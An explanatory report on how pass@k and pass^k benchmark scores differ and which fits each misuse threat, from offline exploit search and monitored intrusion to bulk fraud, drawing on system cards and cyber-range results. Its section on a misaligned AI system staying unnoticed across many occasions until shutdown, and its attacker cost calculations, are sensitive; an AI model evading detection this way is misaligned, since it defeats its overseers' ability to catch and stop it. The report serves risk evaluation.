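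*SWE Atlas* covers programming work other than fixing bugs. Its 284 tasks comprise 124 questions about a large body of code, 90 requests for new tests, and 70 requests to reorganise code without changing what it does. With three attempts at each task, agents' pass@3 scores are two to three times their pass^3 scores. The best-scoring agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the company's Codex software, had a pass@1 of 43.5% and solved 29.2% of the tasks all three times.

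*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models three attempts at each of 97 tasks, most of them in industrial quality control. For example, before analysing the reject rate on a circuit-board line, the agent has to check whether the inspectors agree on which boards to reject. If they don't, the reject rate is unreliable and the agent should stop. An attempt succeeds only if every decision of this kind is right. Across the models, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and pass^3 from 10% to 29%.

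The results by type of task show that a model's two scores can match because it passes the same tasks every time or because it fails every attempt. In 31 tasks, the right decision was to stop early. GPT-6 Astra passed ten of these on all three attempts and never passed the other 21, so it had no gap between the scores. Kimi K3 passed 11 at least once but only three every time. In another 18 tasks, the agent had to switch to a different analysis. Eight of the 13 models failed every attempt at these, so they had no gap either.

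As on τ-bench, faults outside the agent cause some of the mixed results. Thinkingbox counts server errors and other technical faults as failures. Its developers examined a sample of 9,157 conversations, and 63 of them (0.7%) ended in such a fault. At that rate, an agent that would otherwise pass a task every time has a 13% chance of failing at least once in 20 attempts.

The grader can also be inconsistent. *SWE Atlas* uses a language model to check each answer against a list of requirements. When the researchers had this grader assess the same 30 answers five times, it gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of the requirements. At that rate, an answer with ten requirements would have about an 8% chance of including at least one with inconsistent verdicts. This lowers pass^3 slightly, but not enough to explain a two- or threefold drop.

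### How the choice of score changes the ranking

On Thinkingbox, GPT-6 Astra scores 58.3% with one attempt and Kimi K3 scores 57.4%, a difference well within the margin of error. With 20 attempts, Kimi K3 leads GPT-6 Astra by 23 points on pass@20 but trails it by 29 points on the published pass^20. Of the 18 models, Kimi K3 ranks first on pass@20 and sixth on pass^20. Claude Opus 5 ranks first on both pass@1 and pass^20 but ninth on pass@20.

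*FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing tasks with eight attempts each, has several near-ties of this kind. The table gives pass^k.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 4 | k = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

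Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are level at k = 1. By k = 8, Kimi K3's pass^k score has dropped to zero, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's has hardly changed since k = 4 because the model passes a fixed group of tasks every time. Gemini 3.8 Flash is also level with GPT-5.6 Sol at k = 8, after trailing it by 16 points at k = 1.

GPT-6 Astra was far more consistent than GPT-5.6 Sol on Thinkingbox, but it is less consistent here. So a model's consistency on one set of tasks does not reliably predict its consistency on another.

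In *SWE Atlas*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding program, and Claude Opus 4.6 ran in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program in which the model can only type commands. Sonnet averaged 31.6% on a single attempt and Opus averaged 31.8%, but Sonnet solved 14.4% of the tasks on all three attempts and Opus solved 21.1%. The software may account for part of that difference. GPT-5.4 averaged 5.5 points more in Codex than in mini-SWE-agent, but it solved only one more task on all three attempts.

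In Peng and colleagues' results, too, models rank differently on the two scores. With their three task types combined, GPT-6 Astra is fifth on pass@3 and first on pass^3. GLM-5.3-Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Z.ai, ties for first on pass@3 and is eighth on pass^3.

The choice of score affects the apparent gaps between models as well as their order. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests 19 models, with five attempts at each of 467 tasks that require long series of calls to other software. The best and worst models are 7 points apart on pass@5, 20.5 on pass@1 and 44 on pass^5. If all 19 were equally good, chance alone would put the best and worst about 7 points apart on pass^5. Someone who looked only at pass@5 would conclude that the weakest model was nearly as good as the strongest.

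### Have newer models narrowed the gap?

The strongest evidence that the two scores can be close comes from *APIFlow-Bench*, where the leading models lose only 1.8 to 3.8 points between pass@1 and pass^5. High averages alone do not explain this, since a model that succeeded 90% of the time on every task would have a pass^5 of 59%, a loss of 31 points. The leading models lose so little because they fail mostly on the same tasks each time.

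Smaller models on the same test are much less consistent, and newer ones are not always more consistent than older ones. The score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini drops 26.3 points from pass@1 to pass^5, while that of the older GPT-5 mini drops 14.6.

Thinkingbox makes it possible to compare older and newer models from the same developers. The next table groups its 507 tasks by whether each model passed them in none, some or all of 20 attempts.

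| Model | Never | Sometimes | Always |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 222 | 215 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80 | 411 | 16 |
| Kimi K3 | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 109 | 386 | 12 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54 | 415 | 38 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77 | 386 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 67 | 358 | 82 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 147 | 129 | 231 |

The gap between pass@20 and the unbiased pass^20 is the "sometimes" column as a share of the 507 tasks. It shrank by a quarter from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, but hardly changed between the two Kimi models and grew slightly between the two Qwen models. Both scores were higher for the newer model in all three families, and the gap hardly changed where they rose by similar amounts.

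GPT-6 Astra has by far the narrowest gap of the ten models. It passed nearly three times as many tasks on every attempt as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it also failed more than twice as many on every attempt, and its average was 3.6 points lower. On *FinancialAuditBench*, where the two models have the same average, GPT-6 Astra's pass^k fell more than Sol's as k increased. Even Claude Opus 5.5, the best model on that test, had a pass@8 of 0.87 and a pass^8 of 0.44. Newer models have therefore narrowed the gap on some tests, but not in general.

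The gap between the two scores can widen for a while as a model improves, because the model may go from never solving a task to sometimes solving it before it always solves it. Peng and colleagues saw something similar when they changed the instructions on 32 tasks. Telling GPT-6 Astra that it was allowed to stop raised its accuracy on decisions to stop or change course from 21% to 70%. The share of tasks on which its three attempts disagreed also rose, from 4% to 12%.

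Developers can use the gap to choose what to train on. Milletarì and Kundu point out that when pass@k is well above pass@1, the model can find solutions that it does not produce consistently, and that further training can make those solutions more likely. They add that pass@k does not predict or limit how well the model will do after training.

The Thinkingbox researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B in this way. They selected 187 practice tasks, none from the test, that they estimated it solved between 8% and 90% of the time. The training rewarded attempts that passed all the checks. The model's average success rate on the test then rose from 51.7% to 60.8%, higher than that of GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.

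## Which threats does each metric fit?

The right score depends on how the harm would come about. Four questions about a threat go most of the way to choosing one:

- How many attempts can the actor make?
- Does the actor have a success checker?
- What does a failed attempt cost?
- Does the harm require one success, a large total of successes, or success every time?

The actor is usually a person misusing a model, but it can also be the model itself.

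*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises testers to start from the decision that a test will inform, then write down the threat model, work out which capabilities the threat depends on, and set the level at which those capabilities become dangerous. In its worked example, an official has to decide whether to allow the release of a model that software developers might use to attack the critical infrastructure where they work. One possible danger level is the ability to write code that spreads through the network and does damage 10% of the time.

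Gekker and colleagues say little about repeated attempts. They note that testers can limit the number of attempts to imitate the limits on a real attacker, but they leave the number of runs to the wider risk assessment. They also write that it is "a threat-model specific question" whether a model that succeeds at 5% of tasks is dangerous. They do not match scores to threats, so the matches proposed below are inferences from the scores' definitions and basic probability, not an established standard.

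Password research offers a precedent. *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) describes measuring a password's strength by the number of guesses an attacker with a particular cracking program would need. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) points out that someone at a login page can typically try several passwords before the system locks them out. Someone who has copied an encrypted file can keep guessing without being locked out, so a password that is good enough for the login page may be too weak for the file. The survey adds that defenders who are unsure of the threat should consider several cracking strategies. By the same reasoning, testers who cannot answer the four questions should report more than one score.

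### One checkable success is enough

Suppose someone wants to find a flaw in a widely used program. They need only one, and they can run a copy on their own machine, where nobody else notices failed attempts and each failure uses up only computing time. Pass@k fits this threat, with k set to the number of attempts they have the computing time to make.

Heelan's *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* describes an experiment of this kind. Agents built on Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had to write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to do something the system should not allow. They targeted a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. With ten runs per agent, they produced more than 40 different exploits across six scenarios. Heelan expects that the number of tokens an organisation can pay for, rather than the number of hackers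 it employs, will soon limit this sort of work.

That prediction holds only if the agent can search for a solution without human help and has a checker that is accurate, fast and automatic. In some of Heelan's scenarios, the exploit had to open a command shell, a program that accepts typed commands. The checker tried to use that shell to make a network connection. QuickJS cannot normally make one, so if the connection arrived, the exploit had worked.

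The actor's budget determines k. A full-length run with Opus 4.5 cost Heelan about $30. If the success rate on some task were 1% at that price, an actor who stopped at the first success would need 100 attempts on average, or $3,000. For a 95% chance of success, the actor would need a budget for 299 attempts, or about $9,000. The pass@1 of 1% is correct, but it doesn't show how little money the actor needs.

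In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report running Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview about a thousand times to look for flaws in the operating system OpenBSD, for less than $20,000 in total. The most serious result was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the realistic cost is that of the whole search.

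Carlini and colleagues told each agent to focus on a different file, so the thousand runs were attempts at different tasks. The relevant metric for such a search is the chance of at least one success across the tasks, which is 1 minus the product of their failure rates. That chance can be much higher than pass@k, as it was on Thinkingbox.

Testers often have a smaller budget than a determined attacker. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) explains that even if Google DeepMind's own staff fail to misuse a model, a bad actor who puts in much more effort might succeed. The company therefore gives people testing a model's defences extra advantages, such as full knowledge of how the defences work. More effort is harder to imitate with pass@k. Milletarì and Kundu define the unbiased estimator only for values of k up to the number of recorded attempts,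 so ten attempts per task cannot directly yield a pass@1,000.

An actor can also spend the money on longer attempts instead of more attempts. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares seven models on simulated attacks. Their performance rose with the amount of computing per attempt and did not plateau in the tests. A pass@k measured with short attempts may therefore underestimate a well-funded actor's chance of success, even if k matches the number of attempts the actor would make.

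How to read task-length horizons also depends on whether an actor can retry. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* focuses on the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That threshold suits an actor who gets one or two tries. An actor who gets ten independent tries and can check each result has an 89% chance of completing a task on which the model succeeds 20% of the time, so much longer tasks may be within reach.

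### A failed attempt can end the campaign

Heelan contrasts exploit writing, where an agent can find a solution offline and use it later, with work that has to happen inside the target's network, such as moving between machines or copying out data. One wrong action there can reveal the agent, and the defenders may then shut down the whole operation. Heelan considers the QuickJS results much weaker evidence about this kind of work.

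The chance of success in this situation lies between pass@1 and pass@k. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that each failure ends the campaign with probability d. Let S be the chance that the campaign eventually succeeds. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails but the campaign continues, and the actor then has the same chance S as before. So

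S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

If the actor can make at most k attempts, the chance is S × [1 − ((1 − p)(1 − d))^k]. The table shows results for p = 0.05.

| Chance that a failure ends the campaign | 1 attempt | Up to 10 | Up to 100 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0 | 5% | 40% | 99% | 100% |
| d = 0.01 | 5% | 39% | 84% | 84% |
| d = 0.1 | 5% | 27% | 34% | 34% |
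| d = 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

The figures equal ordinary pass@k when failures never stop the actor (d = 0), and stay at the single-attempt rate when any failure does (d = 1). At d = 0.1, an actor who kept failing would last ten attempts on average, so being able to make 100 adds little.

The risk implied by the 10% danger level in Gekker and colleagues' example depends on d. If every failed attack alerts the security staff and ends the campaign, the malicious developer has a 10% chance of doing damage. If half of the failures do, the chance is 18%. If none do, the developer will almost certainly succeed eventually.

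Public tests rarely measure d. AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. One range, "The Last Ones", requires a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

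If the 30% success rate is accurate, an attacker with ten fresh attempts would have a 97% chance of completing at least one attack. If half of the failed attacks led to discovery and ended the campaign, the chance would be about 46%, and allowing more attempts would barely raise it.

A later range, Zero Energy, was harder, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards against hacking switched off, succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the counts at 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. With no failures on record for either Astra model, their pass@k and pass^k are the same, and the formula gives 100% for any value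 of d.

Detection still matters. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15.4 hours. In a real network, any suspicious action during those hours could raise an alarm, even in a run that would otherwise have succeeded. To use the formula for a monitored network, testers would need to count each action that might raise an alarm, rather than each run, as an attempt.

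In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), attacking agents succeeded 41–100% of the time on networks without defenders, but only 0–55% of the time once defending agents were added. In one military scenario, a defender built on Claude Opus 4.6 kept the attacker out of all 15 machines. These results do not isolate d, because a defender can also lower p by blocking an attack that would have worked. A success rate from an undefended range is therefore probably too high to use in the formula for a defended network.

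### The actor cannot tell which attempt worked

Pass@k applies only when the actor can recognise a success. Someone with 100 answers and no way to check them still has to choose one. If they pick at random, their chance of being right is p, the same as if they had asked once.

Most real checkers are somewhere between perfect and useless, and the detection formula covers them too. Suppose a checker always accepts a correct result but also accepts a wrong one with probability f, and the actor stops at the first result it accepts. A wrong result that passes the check ends the search, just as discovery ends a break-in. The chance that the accepted result is correct is therefore

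p / (p + (1 − p)f)

When p = 0.05 and the actor's checker wrongly accepts one failure in ten, a result that the checker accepts has a 34% chance of being correct. More attempts do not raise that chance, because they produce more false successes as well as real ones.

In software security, checkers can be very good. Carlini and colleagues used Address Sanitizer, a tool that detects when a program misuses memory. They sent 112 bugs found by Claude Opus 4.6 to the makers of Firefox, and all of them were real. But the tool confirms only that a bug exists, not that an attacker could use it. It detects a 16-year-old bug that Mythos Preview found in the video software FFmpeg, yet Carlini and colleagues think that bug would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Testers therefore need to know exactly what a checker confirms, because a high pass@k for finding crashes does not imply a high pass@k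 for breaking in.

Laboratory advice is much harder to check. If a novice asks a model how to carry out a procedure, gets five different answers, and has no way to judge them, the relevant score is pass@1. The extra answers might still help in three ways.

The novice could ask the model five times and follow the majority. If there is only one possible wrong answer, and the model is right 60% of the time on average, the majority will be right 68% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right 32% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single answer. Votes are also hard to count when the answers are detailed instructions, because two answers may agree on most steps but differ on the one that matters.

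The novice could check the procedures by trying them in a laboratory, but this would be slow and expensive. The score would then be pass@k, with k limited by the novice's time and materials, not by the number of answers the model can write. Someone who could test three answers, each with a 20% chance of being right, would have a 49% chance of finding a correct one. This assumes that the novice carries out each procedure properly, since a correct answer may otherwise appear to fail.

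The novice might also ask another model to judge the answers. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this. It tests how far chatbots would help someone with general scientific knowledge but no expertise in the field and no laboratory. A language model rated how usable the harmful content was. On a 100-point scale, its ratings were 18.4 points higher than those of three human experts, who agreed closely with one another, though it ranked the content in roughly the same order as they did, with a correlation of 0.63.

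A novice might use a judge like this to pick the best of several answers, but could not rely on it to determine whether that answer was good enough.

A threat can also include both a part the actor can check and a part they cannot. Anyone can see whether a chatbot has refused a request, but a novice cannot tell whether its advice is correct. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, and its advice is correct in 20% of those cases. A novice who asks up to 20 times has an 88% chance of getting an answer. If they follow the first answer, their chance of having correct advice is 20% of that, or about 18%. An expert who could recognise correct advice, and kept asking for up to 20 attempts until it appeared, would have a 33% chance of getting it.

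### Attacks with several steps

Pass^k may seem to fit an attack with many steps, since every step has to succeed. If each of ten steps works 90% of the time and the attacker gets one try at each, the chance of completing them all is 0.9^10, or 35%.

But attackers can often try a step again. With three tries per step, the chance of failing all three is 0.1^3, or one in a thousand. The chance of completing all ten steps is then 0.999^10, or 99%. In general, with n steps and m tries at each, it is

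(1 − (1 − p)^m)^n

The expression in the outer brackets is pass@m for a single step. Each step needs only one success, so the score for a chain with retries is the product of its steps' pass@m scores. Pass^k would be the wrong score because it requires every try to succeed, including tries the attacker would never need to make.

An attacker's chance of success also depends on where they can resume after a failure. An attacker who has to start over each time, and can run the whole ten-step chain three times, has a 72% chance of completing it at least once. Retrying each step instead gives a 99% chance, even though both plans allow at most 30 step attempts in total.

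Detection reduces the benefit of retries. Suppose the attacker can retry each step of a ten-step chain without limit, but each failed try ends the campaign with probability d. The detection formula gives the chance of getting past one step, and raising it to the tenth power gives the chance of completing the chain. If each try has a 90% chance of success, the chance of completing the chain is 90% at d = 0.1, 58% at d = 0.5, and 35% at d = 1, where every failure ends the campaign.

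All of these figures assume that a second try is as likely to succeed as the first. This is wrong when the model lacks the knowledge for a step. If a model can always do 90% of the steps that attacks require and can never do the other 10%, its chance of completing ten randomly chosen steps is still 35%, but retries would not raise that chance.

For this reason, testing the whole chain is usually better than multiplying scores for separate steps. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes one such test, in which the model has to plan an attack, adapt and recover from failures. The success rate on a complete attack already accounts for retries within it, so testers can treat the whole attack as one task. Pass@k then gives the chance that an attacker who can start over unnoticed will succeed at least once in k attempts. If a failed attack may end the campaign, the detection formula applies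 instead.

A model that never finishes an attack chain may still be dangerous if a person can take over where it gets stuck. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones over ten attempts. Three attempts reached the end, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps. Gekker and colleagues recommend giving a model that works alone credit only for completing the whole task, and using an average over the separate parts for a model that helps a human attacker.

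### Harm that grows with every success

In bulk fraud, the criminal does not depend on any one victim, and each success adds to the harm. If the test tasks resemble the real targets, the expected number of successes is pass@1, the average success rate per attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts.

Suppose a model writes 100,000 fraudulent messages. If one in a thousand works, the expected number of victims is 100, and if one in ten thousand works, it is ten. Pass@100,000 is over 99.9% in both cases and pass^100,000 is practically zero, so neither metric reflects the tenfold difference in harm.

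The expected total is correct even if the attempts are not independent, but the actual total may then be much less predictable. For example, if a new spam filter will probably stop either all of the messages or none of them, the expected total lies between two very different outcomes. If victims would lose different amounts, the expected loss is each victim's possible loss times the chance of success against that victim, summed over all victims.

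Carlini and colleagues ran a test in which volume matters in a similar way. They gave Mythos Preview one run at each of roughly 7,000 points where data enters open-source programs. It took complete control of the program in ten cases, each on a separate target, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Mythos Preview's success rate was only about one in 700, but an attacker willing to target any weak program would care more about the ten successes.

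A simple total counts each repeated success as new harm. That is reasonable for fraud, where each payment is a new loss, but not for finding software flaws, where finding the same flaw 100 times adds nothing to finding it once. Carlini and colleagues assigned agents to different files partly to avoid such duplicates. Testers should count distinct flaws in this kind of search.

### Only one try is possible

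Some actors get only one chance, perhaps because the opportunity lasts a few minutes or because a failure would expose them. Their chance of success is then p for that task. A benchmark's overall pass@1 is a good substitute for p only if its tasks are about as difficult as the real one. An actor who can choose the target will probably pick one where the model does better than average.

An attacker who gets only one try at the real target may still be able to practise on a copy until an attack works. If each attempt on the copy succeeds 5% of the time, 100 attempts give a 99% chance of finding at least one working attack. If attacks that work on the copy also work on the real target 80% of the time, the attacker's chance of success is about 80%, compared with 4% for one attempt without practice. Before choosing pass@1, testers therefore need to ask whether the attacker can practise this way.

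### Success is necessary every time

Pass^k fits a threat in which one failure would prevent the harm. Shah and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean that an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Suppose a misaligned system could do serious harm only by acting unnoticed over a long period, and its developer would shut it down the first time anyone noticed. The system would then need k successes in a row, where each success means getting through one occasion unnoticed.

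If a system must succeed on every occasion, its chance of doing so falls quickly as the number of occasions grows, even when its success rate on each is high. A system that goes unnoticed 99% of the time has a 37% chance of going unnoticed on all of 100 occasions and a 0.004% chance on all of 1,000. To have an even chance over 1,000 occasions, it would need a success rate of about 99.93% on each.

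Pass^k also measures repeated attempts at the same task. A system acting over months would face varied situations, so its chance of succeeding every time would be the product of its success rates in each. That may be much lower than pass^k, as with the queue of random Thinkingbox tasks.

The requirement is weaker if some failures have no consequences. If a failure leads to a shutdown with probability d, the chance of lasting through k occasions is (1 − (1 − p)d)^k. With p = 0.99 and d = 0.1, a system would have a 90% chance of lasting through 100 occasions, compared with 37% if every failure led to a shutdown.

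A low pass^k is reassuring only if the harm requires an unbroken run of successes. A system with a 99% success rate would average 99 successes before its first failure. If each success did some damage, the total could be large by the time anyone noticed. If one act at a well-chosen moment were enough to cause the harm, the relevant figure would be the chance of success at that moment. Evaluators therefore need to answer the last of the four questions, how many successes the harm requires, before treating inconsistent performance as reassuring.

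### Scenarios and scores

The table applies the four questions to the cases above. The assumptions matter more than the scenario names, since changing one assumption, such as adding a security team, can change which score fits.

| Scenario | Assumptions | Score that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for a flaw in one program on one's own machine | Reliable checker; failures cost only computing time; one success is enough | pass@k, with k set by the actor's budget |
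| Searching many programs for a flaw in any of them | As above, but the attempts are at different tasks | Chance of at least one success across all the tasks |
| Breaking into a monitored network | The actor can see whether an attempt worked; each failure ends the campaign with probability d | p / (p + (1 − p)d), or the version with a limit of k attempts |
| Multi-step attack without retries | One try at each step; every step has to work | Success rate on the whole chain |
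| Multi-step attack with retries | The actor can see which steps worked and repeat the others unnoticed | Success rate on the whole chain with retries allowed, then pass@k if the actor can start over |
| Novice following laboratory advice | No way to tell right answers from wrong ones | pass@1; pass@k only for the number of answers the novice can test |
| Bulk fraud | Many targets; every success adds to the harm | pass@1 times the number of attempts |
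| One live try without rehearsal | A failure is final; one success is enough | p for that task |
| One live try after rehearsal | The actor can practise on a copy that has a reliable checker | pass@k on the copy, times the chance that the result works on the real target |
| AI system acting unnoticed over a long period | One failure prevents the harm; the same kind of task recurs | pass^k; for varied tasks, the product of their success rates |

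## Which scores do developers and official testers report for dangerous capabilities?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a system card for each leading model that describes the model's abilities and the company's safety tests. The hacking results in their July and September 2026 cards come partly from their own staff and partly from outside testers, mainly AISI and the security company Irregular. Most are average success rates or counts of the tasks that a model solved at least once. None is a pass^k score, although the testers often ran each task several times and could have calculated one.

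### OpenAI's reasons for using pass@1

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, sets two danger levels for hacking ability, High and Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes CVE-Bench among its tests for the High level. In this benchmark, a model has to break into web applications with real vulnerabilities. It is given neither the source code nor a description of the flaw, so it has to probe each application remotely. OpenAI used 34 of the benchmark's 40 challenges and reported pass@1 over three attempts.

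OpenAI lists CVE-Bench as a test of "consistency in operations". OpenAI says consistency matters because it affects the cost of using a model to find vulnerabilities and may help an attacker evade detection systems that look for many attempts.

Those are good reasons to care about consistency, but pass@1 does not measure it. Models with the same average success rate can differ widely in how consistently they succeed. OpenAI ran three attempts per challenge, so it could also have reported pass^3.

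How well pass@1 predicts an attacker's costs depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker tries many websites once each and will accept any success, the average cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by pass@1. If the attacker wants one particular website, the cost also depends on how success rates vary across websites. A model with a 50% success rate on every website needs two attempts on average. A model with a 90% success rate on half the websites and 10% on the other half has the same pass@1 but needs 5.6 attempts on average, because the hard websites take an average of ten each.

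Pass@1 is the right score if one failed attempt would alert the security team and end the campaign. But the team might also notice the probing within a successful attempt, so a high pass@1 on CVE-Bench is weak evidence that a model can avoid detection.

Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dropped CVE-Bench as saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum to tell them apart. The choice between pass@1 and pass^3 also matters less near the maximum. A model with a pass@1 of 98%, averaged over three attempts per challenge, must have solved at least 94% of the challenges on all three attempts.

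OpenAI used a different approach to find out whether GPT-5.6 Sol had reached the Critical level. In a test called VulnLMP, the model could investigate widely used software for days at a time, following many leads in parallel, and a separate checker decided which results were real. This resembles pass@k with a large k and a good success checker. It suits the purpose because a developer can rule out an ability only by giving the model ample opportunity to show it. Sol found promising flaws but did not turn any of them into a complete working attack.

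### ExploitBench has more than one scoring rule

ExploitBench consists of 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. For each one, the model receives the vulnerable program and the patch that fixed it, and must build an exploit. A grader checks for 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to arbitrary code execution (running any code the attacker chooses).

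OpenAI and Anthropic both report a score called "Cap Percent" or "Cap%", but they calculate it differently.

| Models | Attempts counted per vulnerability | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 5 | Every milestone reached in any attempt |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 5 | The same, but full marks if any attempt achieves code execution |
| Claude Opus 5 (July), Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | 3, chosen at random from 5 | Milestones reached across the three attempts |

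Counting five attempts instead of three can only raise the score. Pooling attempts also gives credit for combinations of milestones that the model never reached in a single attempt. If one attempt leaks a memory address and another gains the ability to overwrite memory, both milestones count for that vulnerability, although a real attacker would need both in the same exploit.

Pooling attempts gives higher scores in Anthropic's figures. In its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports an average of 10.14 of the 16 milestones per attempt, or 63%, in one version of the test. The pooled score for that version was 70%. For Mythos 5, the average was 68% and the pooled score was 78%.

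GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, so at least one of its five attempts at each vulnerability achieved code execution. This measure fits the threat of an attacker who works on a copy of the browser and needs only one exploit. It is a poor measure of reliability, since a model that succeeded in only one of five attempts at each vulnerability would get the same score. OpenAI warns that Astra may have seen some of these old vulnerabilities in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead.

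Anthropic also counts complete exploits, and its card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports code execution in 222 of 410 attempts, or 54%. That figure is an average, while Astra's 100% is a best-of-five score, so the two don't show that Astra is nearly twice as good. Mythos 5.1 made ten attempts at each of 41 vulnerabilities, so its 222 successes must cover at least 23 of them and could cover all 41. The share it exploited at least once is therefore between 56% and 100%.

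In half of the 410 attempts, the software prompted the model to continue in the same conversation if it stopped early, so a single attempt could include several tries. This raised Mythos 5.1's average from 11.80 milestones to 12.61. Real attackers can do the same, so a test that ends when the model first stops may underestimate what one attempt can achieve.

Mythos 5.2 succeeded Mythos 5.1 on November 9, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos and Fable are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

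### What an average reveals about consistency

An average close to 0% or 100% limits how inconsistent a model can be. Anthropic's Firefox 147 test starts from 50 groups of crashes in the browser and gives the model five attempts at each. Mythos 5.1 produced a full exploit in 245 of the 250 attempts. The five failures were spread over one to five groups, so the model succeeded every time on 45 to 49 of the 50, and its pass^5 is between 90% and 98%.

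Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of the 250 attempts, or 52%, but this average doesn't show how the successes were spread across the groups. The model may have succeeded every time on as many as 26 groups or on none. Its pass^5 is therefore between 0% and 52%, and its pass@5 between 54% and 100%. Publishing the number of successes for each group would give the exact scores.

In another Anthropic test, OSS-Fuzz, the total number of successes matters more than the average, as in the similar search by Carlini and colleagues. The test covers about 830 points where data enters open-source programs. Mythos 5.1 took control of the program's execution at 17 of them, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and four for Opus 5.

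OpenAI gives both kinds of score for SRE-Bench, which contains 262 compiled programs. The model has to work out what each program does without its source code, and a program counts as solved only if the model meets all six objectives. With four attempts at each program, Astra solved 260 (99.2%) at least once and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 180 (68.7%). OpenAI counts the tokens from all four attempts, including failed ones.

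OpenAI's grader has the answers, but someone studying an unfamiliar program may be unable to tell which of the four analyses is right. The pass@1 score, which OpenAI also plots, is more relevant to that user than pass@4. The two scores could differ greatly, since a pass@4 of 99.2% from four attempts is compatible with any average success rate per attempt from 25% to 99%.

For some tests, developers vary the length of each attempt rather than the number of attempts. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn 869 known vulnerabilities into working exploits. Anthropic reports how many the model exploits with time limits of two and six hours, and OpenAI plots the success rate against the number of tokens the model writes. These results help estimate what a better-funded attacker could do with one longer attempt, but they do not show how much a second attempt would add.

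### Irregular reports both scores for attack scenarios

Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can carry out a complete multi-stage attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model solved 7 of 11 scenarios, or 64%, but succeeded in 28% of attempts on average.

In September, Irregular compared Sol with GPT-6 Astra on ten scenarios. The last column of the table is calculated from the published figures and assumes an equal number of attempts at each scenario.

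| Model | Solved at least once | Average success rate | Average on the scenarios it solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7 of 11 | 28% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (September) | 6 of 10 | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 9 of 10 | 59% | 66% |

Even on the scenarios Sol could solve, it failed more often than it succeeded. Astra solved 1.5 times as many scenarios as Sol, but its average success rate was more than twice Sol's because it was also more reliable on the scenarios it could solve.

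According to Anthropic, the scenarios include defensive monitoring that responds to the attack and simulated employees with varying levels of alertness. In a real network like this, an attacker could lose access after a failed attempt. The average then reflects the attacker's chance of success better than the share of scenarios the model solved at least once does. Anthropic itself publishes only averages for nine of the scenarios, which were 33.7% for Opus 5 and 47.0% for Mythos 5.

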